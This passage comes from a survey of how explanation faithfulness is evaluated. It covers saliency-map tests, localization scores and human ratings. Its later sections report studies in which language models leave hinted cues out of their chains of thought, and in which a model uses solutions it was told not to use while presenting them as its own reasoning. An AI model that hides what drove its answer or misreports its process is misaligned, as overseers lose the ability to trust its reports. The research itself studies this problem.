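Binder and colleagues conclude that the parameter test can show whether randomising a network affects a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. Used as a pass/fail test, it excludes very little. In the experiments by Hedström and colleagues, every method's maps changed at least somewhat, including those from guided backpropagation, so every method passed. An edge detector would still fail, because its output doesn't depend on the network.

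The stronger evidence against guided backpropagation is that its maps hardly depend on the class, and the dispute over similarity scores doesn't affect this evidence. In this respect, choosing the sharper map over the gradient did lose information about the decision. This doesn't show that sharper maps are less faithful in general. SmoothGrad maps look cleaner than raw gradients and still changed substantially in the label test, and guided backpropagation did better than the gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred the image. A sharp outline is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, and how much faithfulness people lose by preferring one depends on how the explainer produces it.

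Recent results confirm that whether a saliency map passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the built-in saliency map of a medical image classifier. After randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But the correlation between their patch rankings was negative, and the overlap between their most important tenths of patches was 0.109, against 0.10 by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, the scores 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the same scores in reverse order.

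Researchers have also added better controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather-forecasting networks, randomises the weights with five different seeds and compares the maps with each other and with the input. The comparison with the input directly checks for the kind of copying that Nie and colleagues described. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) would extend the approach to every method of studying a network's internals. It proposes treating a random network as the null hypothesis, so that a finding counts only if it is clearly stronger than the same method's finding on a network that has learned nothing, and it calls even this "a low bar". The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent signs of brain activity from a standard analysis.

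*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper using saliency maps report at least one randomisation test. But visual appeal still influences how researchers make these maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise in its maps reflects real features of the network, but smooths it away with SmoothGrad to make the maps easier to interpret.

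## Is a saliency map better when it highlights the object?

Comparing saliency maps by eye is slow, and two people may prefer different maps. Many researchers therefore score maps on *localization*, or how well the map picks out the object named by the label. A program can compute this score because public image collections often include boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. The score is still a form of approval, because it measures agreement with a region that a person marked.

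### Scoring a map against a box

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the **pointing game**. An explanation method takes a photograph and the category of an object in it, such as "chair", and produces a saliency map for that category. The map scores a hit if its strongest point falls on any chair that annotators marked, or within 15 pixels of one. The final score is the hit rate averaged over categories.

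Other scores use more of the map. Overlap scores keep the pixels above some threshold and compute their IoU with the human outline, just as for highlighted words. A third kind measures how much of the total saliency lies inside a region $B$, where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$:

$$\text{share}(B) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to find objects with classifiers that had learned only from labels, and the pointing game suits that purpose. The game is a weaker test of explanations, partly because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% without using a classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that explains a network's output by dividing it among the pixels, scored 68.1% on one network. Zhang and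 colleagues also reported results on a harder subset with smaller objects and other categories in view, where pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and their best method scored 72.3%.

One of their failure cases points to a more serious problem. The map for "sink" highlighted the tap, which they attribute to taps and sinks often appearing together. If they are right, the network may have been using the tap to recognise the sink. The map would then be accurate, even though the pointing game counts it as a miss.

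### Localization and trust in the Grad-CAM paper

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) required a good explanation to "localize the target category in the image" and show fine detail. They drew a box around the largest bright area of each map and compared it with the object's true box. On ImageNet, the localization error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for gradient maps. They also ran a version of the pointing game in which maps could be used to reject classes absent from the photograph. Grad-CAM scored 70.6%, against 60.3% for Zhang and colleagues' method.

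In a separate experiment on trust, 54 crowdworkers compared maps from two networks that had both labelled a photograph correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured the network that was more accurate overall. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The maps helped people recognise the more accurate network, but the ratings don't show whether either kind of map was faithful.

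Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They covered patches of each image, measured how much the network's score changed, and correlated those changes with the maps. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for the method from Zhang and colleagues, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM, which located objects best, was also the most faithful of the three in this comparison, although none of the correlations is high.

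Some papers don't distinguish a saliency map's faithfulness from its agreement with humans. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and overlap with human outlines among the measures of fidelity, another word for faithfulness. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for visual explanations, describes highlighting influential regions and matching human reasoning as if they were a single goal.

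### The horse and the photographer's tag

How well a saliency map highlights the object can indicate its faithfulness only if the classifier uses the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how, when the classifier doesn't, people see the object highlighted, conclude that the classifier used it, and accept a false map because it confirms what they expected.

In a well-known example from PASCAL VOC 2007, the dataset on which Zhang and colleagues first ran the pointing game, about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a small tag naming their source. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these images overlooked the tags for many years.

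*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. Both did well on the test images. LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a tag in the corner.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the images, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These tests don't depend on LRP being right, so they establish that the tag mattered.

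Suppose two explainers describe the Fisher vector classifier's decision on a tagged photograph. One puts all its saliency on the tag in the corner, and the other puts it all on the horse, which stands well away from the tag.

| Map | Pointing game | Share of saliency on the horse | Consistent with cutting out the tag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag highlighted | miss | 0% | yes |
| Horse highlighted | hit | 100% | no |

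A developer who chose between these explainers by localization would keep the misleading one.

The classifier relied on the tag in only some of the photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its maps by similarity and found four ways of recognising a horse. Two used the tag, one used the horse and rider, and one used hurdles and other surroundings. Even for one classifier and one label, localization would be a reasonable test on some photographs and a misleading one on others. The neural network also had a fault, recognising aeroplanes partly from the blue padding added at the edges to make images square. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the maps by hand.

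### Planting the cause

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels a classifier uses. Some researchers therefore build the images themselves, so that they know what a correct map should highlight.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Their collection, BAM, has 100,000 images covering every combination of ten objects and ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, but slightly raised the scene network's accuracy, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

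A faithful explainer should therefore give the dog much more saliency for the object network than for the scene network. With $G(f)$ as the average saliency on the object for network $f$, Yang and Kim measure the difference:

$$\text{contrast} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

An explainer that always outlined the dog would score well in the pointing game for both networks, but its contrast would be zero. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency maps. In a related experiment, Yang and Kim varied how useful a pasted dog was for naming the scene. Grad-CAM's saliency on the dog closely followed these changes, while guided backpropagation kept showing the dog's edges, much as it had in the randomization tests.

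Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it hardly changed any of the network's outputs. Most of the explainers still gave that area much more saliency in over 80% of images. The gradient and Grad-CAM were the exceptions. But the gradient did poorly on contrast, so they advise choosing an explainer by the kind of error that matters most in its intended use.

A network may ignore a planted cue if the original image already contains enough information. To prevent this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the original images no longer helped predict the labels. They then altered every image whose new label was positive, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that ignores the alteration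 would average only 50% accuracy, so one that scores above 95% must be using it.

Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 passed that mark. Nearly all the saliency should then have fallen inside the altered region. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the share formula above, setting $B$ to the altered region instead of the bird. The best of the five explainers, SHAP, put an average of 69% of the saliency there, but the region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40%. None of the explainers came consistently close to 100%.

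The explainers usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can correctly answer "negative" because there is no watermark, but a missing watermark is hard to highlight on a map. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues count the place where a watermark would have been as part of the correct region.

If someone had scored these maps against outlines of the birds, a map confined to the bird could have received a perfect score even though the bird carried no information about the label. The planted cues are cruder than most real ones, so good results on them don't guarantee good results on real cues. Poor results are more informative, since an explainer that misses an obvious cue may well miss a subtle one. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on a network with a known cue before using an explainer on the real network.

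### Heat maps and radiologists

In medicine, researchers often compare saliency maps with the areas that specialists mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven explainers on ten findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists also outlined the findings for comparison.

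The best combination used Grad-CAM. On average, its overlap (IoU) with the reference was 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its pointing game score was 29.4% worse. Its overlap was 76.2% worse for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Some maps did poorly on one measure but well on the other, including one with an IoU of only 0.078 that still scored a hit in the pointing game.

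Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the result as a shortcoming of the heat maps. Saporta and colleagues are more careful in their paper, explaining that a low score can mean that the map misrepresents a network that uses the right part of the image, that the map correctly shows a network using the wrong part, or that both the map and the network are at fault. The horse example adds the possibility that an inaccurate map of a flawed network scores well.

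| | Accurate map | Inaccurate map |
|---|---|---|
| **Network uses the diseased area** | high score | usually a low score |
| **Network uses something else** | low score | low or high score |

The network was excellent at detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, scoring 0.969 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but Grad-CAM's strongest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network might have relied on other signs that a patient was seriously ill, or the map might have been wrong.

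Low resolution may also be to blame. Grad-CAM produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the researchers stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered roughly 143 pixels in each direction. A map that coarse can't trace a thin tube, even if the network relied on the tube. A radiologist who wants help finding a lesion has good reason to reject such a map, but an auditor who wants to know what the network relied on would need another test.

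### Do the two kinds of score rise together?

Recent studies that measure both localization and faithfulness find no dependable link between them. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks that identify types of brain tumour. One was trained normally, and the other was trained so that its Grad-CAM maps moved with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. The second method used no tumour outlines, but it raised the pointing game score from 27.2% to 36.0% and the share of saliency inside the tumour from 11.2% to 18.0%.

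Of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one worsened, and one did not change. When the researchers restored pixels to a blank image in order of saliency, the average probability of the predicted class improved from 0.73 to 0.78. When they deleted pixels in the same order, it worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better). The third score, based on removing whole regions, stayed at 0.57. The changes are no larger than the variation between groups of patients, so they are weak evidence of either a gain or a loss.

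For pituitary tumours, the normally trained network was right 94.9% of the time, but its map pointed at the tumour in only 7.1% of cases. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from the rest of the scan, including which slice of the brain it shows. Some of the maps that missed the tumour could therefore accurately show what the network used.

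*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found an even sharper conflict on chest X-rays. It rated Grad-CAM's maps among the more focused, but they scored 0.594 on a test that reveals the image in order of saliency, below a random mask at 0.683. The paper advises caution about the test, which is sensible when random selection does so well. Some newer work reports the two properties separately, as *DAVE* (2026) does for a method of explaining image transformers.

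### When localization is a fair test

The case for localization is strongest when researchers can show, without using a saliency map, that a network depends on the object, because a map that misses the object is then probably wrong. Yang and Kim showed this for their object network, which was 93.1% accurate when they replaced the scenes with plain grey and no better than chance when they removed the objects.

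Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, turn this kind of check into a score. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually revealed the label. They then tested each network on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy on each kind of image. A network with 85% accuracy from the clothing and 20% from the square has a $\Phi$ of 65 points, so a map that highlights only the square is suspect. If the figures are 85% and 80%, the network can use either, and a map that highlights the square may be correct. Zhou and colleagues found such a case in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds. The benchmark treated the background as the only correct answer, but a network could also reach high accuracy from the animals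 alone.

The faithfulness check has to come before the localization score, because a better score doesn't show that the network has changed. Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks on object outlines, and some methods raised the share of saliency on the object by up to 14 points on average without reliably improving faithfulness.

The marked region also has to be as specific as the question. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it used faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The original map would have counted as a hit if the marked region had been a box around the whole person, and removing the person would have confirmed that the network depended on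 them. Someone would have had to mark the face separately from the clothes and equipment to detect the stereotype.

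## Do people's ratings reveal whether an explanation describes the model?

To score localization, someone has to mark the right region in advance, but many explanations, such as a list of rules or a paragraph of text, have no region to mark. For these, it is easier to ask people whether they like the explanation, trust it or find it clear. Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that this kind of evaluation can reward persuasion.

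Herman calls an explanation *descriptive* if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and *persuasive* if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the user. By this definition, even simplification is persuasive. A developer who cuts a decision tree from forty levels to ten makes it less accurate so that people can read it, which is often reasonable. The danger is that users who misunderstand how the model works may prefer explanations that match their misunderstanding. Herman adds that researchers tend to publish and imitate the methods that score best with people, often without knowing why those methods score well.

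Herman's paper includes no experiment, but in *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) demonstrated the danger experimentally. They built a classifier for bail decisions out of readable rules, some of which used race and gender. An algorithm then produced a second set of rules that imitated the classifier's predictions. The algorithm was barred from mentioning race or gender and rewarded for including features people expect to see, such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules than when they saw the real ones.

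The imitation works because other features correlate with race, so rules that never mention race can produce much the same predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanation to mislead, and ordinary explainers may mislead less often. But the experiment shows that people can strongly prefer an explanation because of what it leaves out.

### Asking people to predict the model

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs, rather than ask for their opinion of it. Someone who knows how the model decides should predict its outputs better. In *forward simulation*, people predict the output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and its output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. In both, researchers compare accuracy with and without the explanation, because people can often guess the output from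 the input alone.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates. One set of models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gave weights for the five most important features.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction rarely changes.
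- Prototype showed the most similar stored example.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that would reverse the prediction.
- Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated their predictions. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students could not do well just by giving the correct label every time. Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them "why the system thought what it did". The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with both tests combined.

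| Explainer | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: rating | Income: accuracy | Income: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME on the income data clearly improved accuracy, and it also had the highest rating there. But LIME had the highest rating on the reviews too, where it barely helped, and Composite had the second-highest rating on the income data with almost no gain in accuracy. The margins of error on the accuracy changes are about 9 to 13 points, too wide to rank most of the methods.

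Hase and Bansal also checked whether students predicted better after seeing an explanation they had rated highly. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so the results are not evidence that ratings track usefulness, though they are also consistent with a modest benefit.

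One of their examples shows how a sensible explanation can fail. A model classified the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that prediction. The altered version began "A teary film" and ended "vibrant with devoid events", and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave students no help with the altered version, which lacked the word.

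Usefulness also depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested saliency methods with 1,150 people and found that each method's usefulness varied widely across three scenarios.

### Written explanations

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the counterfactual test to language models. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

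Chen and colleagues score an explanation $e$ by its *precision*. Let $C$ be a set of related questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation, $h_e(x')$ the inferred answer to question $x'$, and $f(x')$ the model's actual answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbb{1}[h_e(x') = f(x')]$$

On factual yes-or-no questions, precision averaged about 80%. People also rated how plausible each explanation was, judging its facts and logic. Across four explanations of the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, while the raters' correlation with each other was 0.388. This near-zero correlation suggests that choosing explanations by approval doesn't improve their precision, but it isn't evidence that doing so lowers it.

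The true correlation may be somewhat higher. Disagreement among raters can't explain such a low figure, but each precision score on the factual questions was based on only about six usable follow-ups, and scores that noisy would make a real correlation look weaker than it is.

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared people's ratings of explanations with the explanations' usefulness to a separate classifier. They trained one version of the language model GPT-2 only to write explanations, and another to write explanations and choose answers. They then gave the classifier the explanations along with the original question.

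On commonsense questions, three of the authors judged that 28.5% of the first version's explanations gave valid reasoning, compared with 10.7% of the second's. Yet the classifier answered 46.0% of questions correctly when trained with the first version's explanations and 46.8% with the second's, compared with 33.8% with no explanations. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the second version's made-up statements sometimes gave the classifier useful hints. For example, when asked how an archaeologist felt about artifacts he knew were fake, the second version wrote an irrelevant sentence about embarrassment. That sentence might still have pointed the classifier towards a better answer than the one under consideration, "painful memories".

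The classifier's accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness, because an explanation can help by giving away the answer. Some human-written explanations in the dataset only state that an option is incorrect. The raters found valid reasoning in only 49% of the human-written explanations, but the classifier reached 94.5% accuracy with them. The study shows that the qualities people value in an explanation differ from those that help a classifier, but doesn't establish whether either kind of explanation described the model that wrote it.

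### More confidence, little more accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Each of the 50 original questions had seven follow-ups, some generated by language models and others made by replacing a key term or adding background facts.

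The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. The largest accuracy gain, 6 points, came on follow-ups with added background facts, while accuracy fell by 2 points on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5. A developer who used confidence to evaluate these explanations would have seen a large improvement where there was little or none.

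Sometimes the explanation made a prediction worse. One volunteer had correctly predicted the model's answer, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and got the answer wrong. Hong and Roth call such an explanation a "persuasive narrative" that doesn't help with the prediction.

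Language models that took the same test seemed to benefit far more than people did, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models could decline to answer, which counted as an error, while people had to answer every time. In one comparison, explanations raised the share of questions the weaker model answered from 57% to 91%, and its overall accuracy from 48% to 81%. Most of that gain came from answering more questions, since its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%.

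Better evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who required a prediction every time. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Other language models predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ the accuracy with it, their score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

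$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

An increase from 70% to 80%, for example, would be a gain of one third. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that the self-explanations contained some information about the model that the other models lacked. But between 5% and 15% of self-explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

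The predictors were language models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that such models can ignore an explanation and predict from what they already know about the task. That would tend to hide an explanation's value, so it doesn't undermine the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. Those gains are also compatible with the near-zero correlation in Chen and colleagues' study, because explanations can help on average even if people can't tell which ones will help.

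### Varying faithfulness directly

None of the studies above controlled how faithful the explanations were. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did, using made-up data and a simulated AI that sorted wavy curves into two classes by whether one short section contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted that section, but for some participants the researchers moved the highlight so that it covered only part of the section. Each of 200 people saw one level of overlap and learned from 20 practice trials with feedback. They then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more trials, where guessing would score 50%.

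| Overlap with the true section | Prediction accuracy | Said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Perceived understanding fell as the explanations became less faithful, so the ratings contained some information about faithfulness. But at 55% overlap, more than a third of people still said they understood the AI, even though the group could barely predict its answers better than chance. Within groups, ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlight was fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly little or not at all otherwise.

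These conditions gave ratings an unusually good chance of revealing whether an explanation described the model. The participants had no prior beliefs about what a curve should look like, so a false highlight couldn't persuade them by matching their expectations. The practice trials also showed them when their predictions were wrong. A judge who reads an explanation citing earlier convictions has strong expectations and usually gets no such feedback.

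The prediction test is also imperfect. Even with a perfect highlight, 28 of 51 people got fewer than 80% of the answers right, so poor predictions don't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Nine of the 23 who did reach 80% described the wrong rule when asked what the AI used, so good predictions don't prove that people have understood the model either.

A more serious problem is that Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules could help people pass a forward test on ordinary defendants, because the rules imitate the classifier's predictions. A counterfactual test that changed only a defendant's race could reveal that the rules are misleading, because someone relying on them would expect the prediction to stay the same.

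### Ratings and real decisions

People who use AI at work are usually trying to make good decisions themselves, not to predict the AI's. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given level. One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

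When 183 people predicted the AI's answer, 62% preferred the similar meals, and their predictions were 64% accurate with either type of explanation. In a second experiment, people judged the fat content with the AI's advice. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs of supposedly similar meals made the error easy to spot.

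The higher-rated explanation was therefore the one that left people more exposed to the AI's mistakes. The prediction test didn't detect this difference either, perhaps because it made people study explanations they might skim when making a decision. Because the AI was simulated, the experiment compares how useful the explanations were, not how faithfully they described a real model.

### What ratings can decide

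A faithful explanation doesn't help people who can't read it or won't look at it. When asked what the AI had used, 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study described only the coloured areas and never mentioned the curve underneath. They may not have understood what the colours were for. Asking people what confuses them is a good way to find such problems. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance.

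Ratings are most reliable for choosing how to present reasons that other tests have established. If tests show that changing a defendant's postcode changes the model's prediction that the defendant will reoffend, ratings can help a developer decide whether to show the judge a chart or a sentence. They can't determine whether the explanation should cite the postcode or the earlier convictions, or whether the court should trust the model.

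Herman similarly proposes that developers first build the most accurate explanation the format allows, and only then adapt it to its readers. The adapted version still needs checking, because a judge might well prefer a list of three factors to a list of ten, but the shorter list could leave out a factor the model used, such as the postcode.

Herman's other proposal is to write the user's expectations into the explainer's objective, where developers can control their influence. Suppose the model gives a risk of $f$, the user expects $u$, and the explanation implies a risk of $e$. A weight $C$ between 0 and 1 represents how strongly users trust their own judgment. Adding Herman's penalty to an ordinary squared error gives:

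$$(e - f)^2 + C(e - u)^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad e = \frac{f + Cu}{1 + C}$$

If the model predicts a risk of 0.9, the user expects 0.3 and $C$ is 0.5, the explanation implies a risk of 0.7, which is a third of the way towards the user's mistaken expectation. The developer can see the size of this distortion and remove it by setting $C$ to zero. When developers choose explanations by ratings alone, the same distortion can occur without anyone measuring it.

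## What does preference training do to a language model's explanations?

Companies that build chatbots usually train them on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a **reward model** learns to predict which response people will prefer. The company then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. Since a response often includes the model's reasoning, this training also rewards reasoning that people approve of. But the training causes unfaithful reasoning only if the reasoning would have been more faithful without it.

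### Was the reasoning faithful to begin with?

A common version of the counterfactual test adds a cue that favours one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this version to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that such cues swayed language models but never appeared in their chains of thought.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When option B was "implausible", it chose B again and explained that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Either explanation sounds reasonable on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options.

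In 2025 Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights, and their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend partly on how researchers detect an acknowledgment. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

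Reasoning models may still be an improvement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned the cue more often than seven ordinary language models, which rarely did.

The source and form of the cue also matter. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's views before asking a question, such as one about a county vote on resettling refugees. They checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. Every model recorded such a decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded such a decision less often when it had to infer the views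 from raw emails or browsing history than when it read a summary.

None of these results is a clean baseline for measuring the effect of preference training, because many of the models had already been through it. For example, Young tested Olmo 3 models, as did Gema and colleagues, and Olmo 3's developers use a preference-training stage.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, provide a better one. They tested Mistral-7B as it was after its initial training on text, before anyone had trained it to follow instructions or please people. They replaced the model's reasoning with a correct version or a corrupted one, for example by changing the numbers, and measured how much the accuracy of its answers changed. If $Z$ is the instruction, $X$ the reasoning and $Y$ the answer, the effect is:

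$$\text{effect} = E(Y \mid Z, do(X)) - E(Y \mid Z)$$

The term $do(X)$ means the researchers set the reasoning themselves. On two of the six maths and logic tasks, changing the reasoning had no statistically significant effect on the answers. Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer can't be a faithful account of how the model reached it, so at least some unfaithfulness probably existed before preference training.

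### An argument that approval favours plausibility

Agarwal and colleagues offer two reasons why language models' explanations are more plausible than faithful. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which makes their explanations sound human by default. Preference training then rewards responses that an evaluator finds coherent, and Agarwal and colleagues regard this as effectively optimizing for plausibility. They hypothesize that the objectives of preference training could conflict with faithfulness, but they don't measure whether it makes explanations less faithful.

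Preference training, like any method that selects for approval, would make a model's explanations less faithful only if honest explanations scored lower than dishonest ones. This is most likely when the model has done something the evaluator would object to.

### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) built two tasks in which each prompt includes a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

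In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice maths problem. The prompt contains a small book of three problems, including this one, along with solutions to this problem and one other. The prompt tells the model not to use the solutions.

In BiasQA, the model chooses between a male and a female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone in a named occupation, such as a toolmaker. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs.

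For the control, the researchers remove the cue by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". If accuracy or the rate of stereotyped answers falls, the model was probably using the cue. A second language model checks whether each response acknowledges using the solutions or a stereotype.

In one problem, the model had to work out how long it takes to finish five tablets at one every 15 minutes. When it wasn't given the solution, it multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes. When it was given the solution, it explained that the first tablet comes at minute 0 and the last at minute 60, and correctly answered 60. The explanation is sound and closely follows the solution in the book, but the model presented it as its own reasoning.

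Ferreira and colleagues first checked whether admitting to the cue lowers a response's score. For 200 maths problems, they had a large language model write a correct response that admitted using the solutions, a correct one that didn't, and a wrong one that didn't. Without the instruction not to use the solutions, the reward model gave both correct responses high scores. With the instruction, it scored the response with the admission lower. This is reasonable, because that response admits breaking a rule. But the reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it can't penalise a response that breaks the rule without admitting it.

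### Choosing the best of 16 responses

The researchers then had the language model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They didn't change the language model. The table compares a single random response with the best of 16.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Math Book** | | |
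| Accuracy with the solution | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy without the solution | 56.4% | 78.6% |
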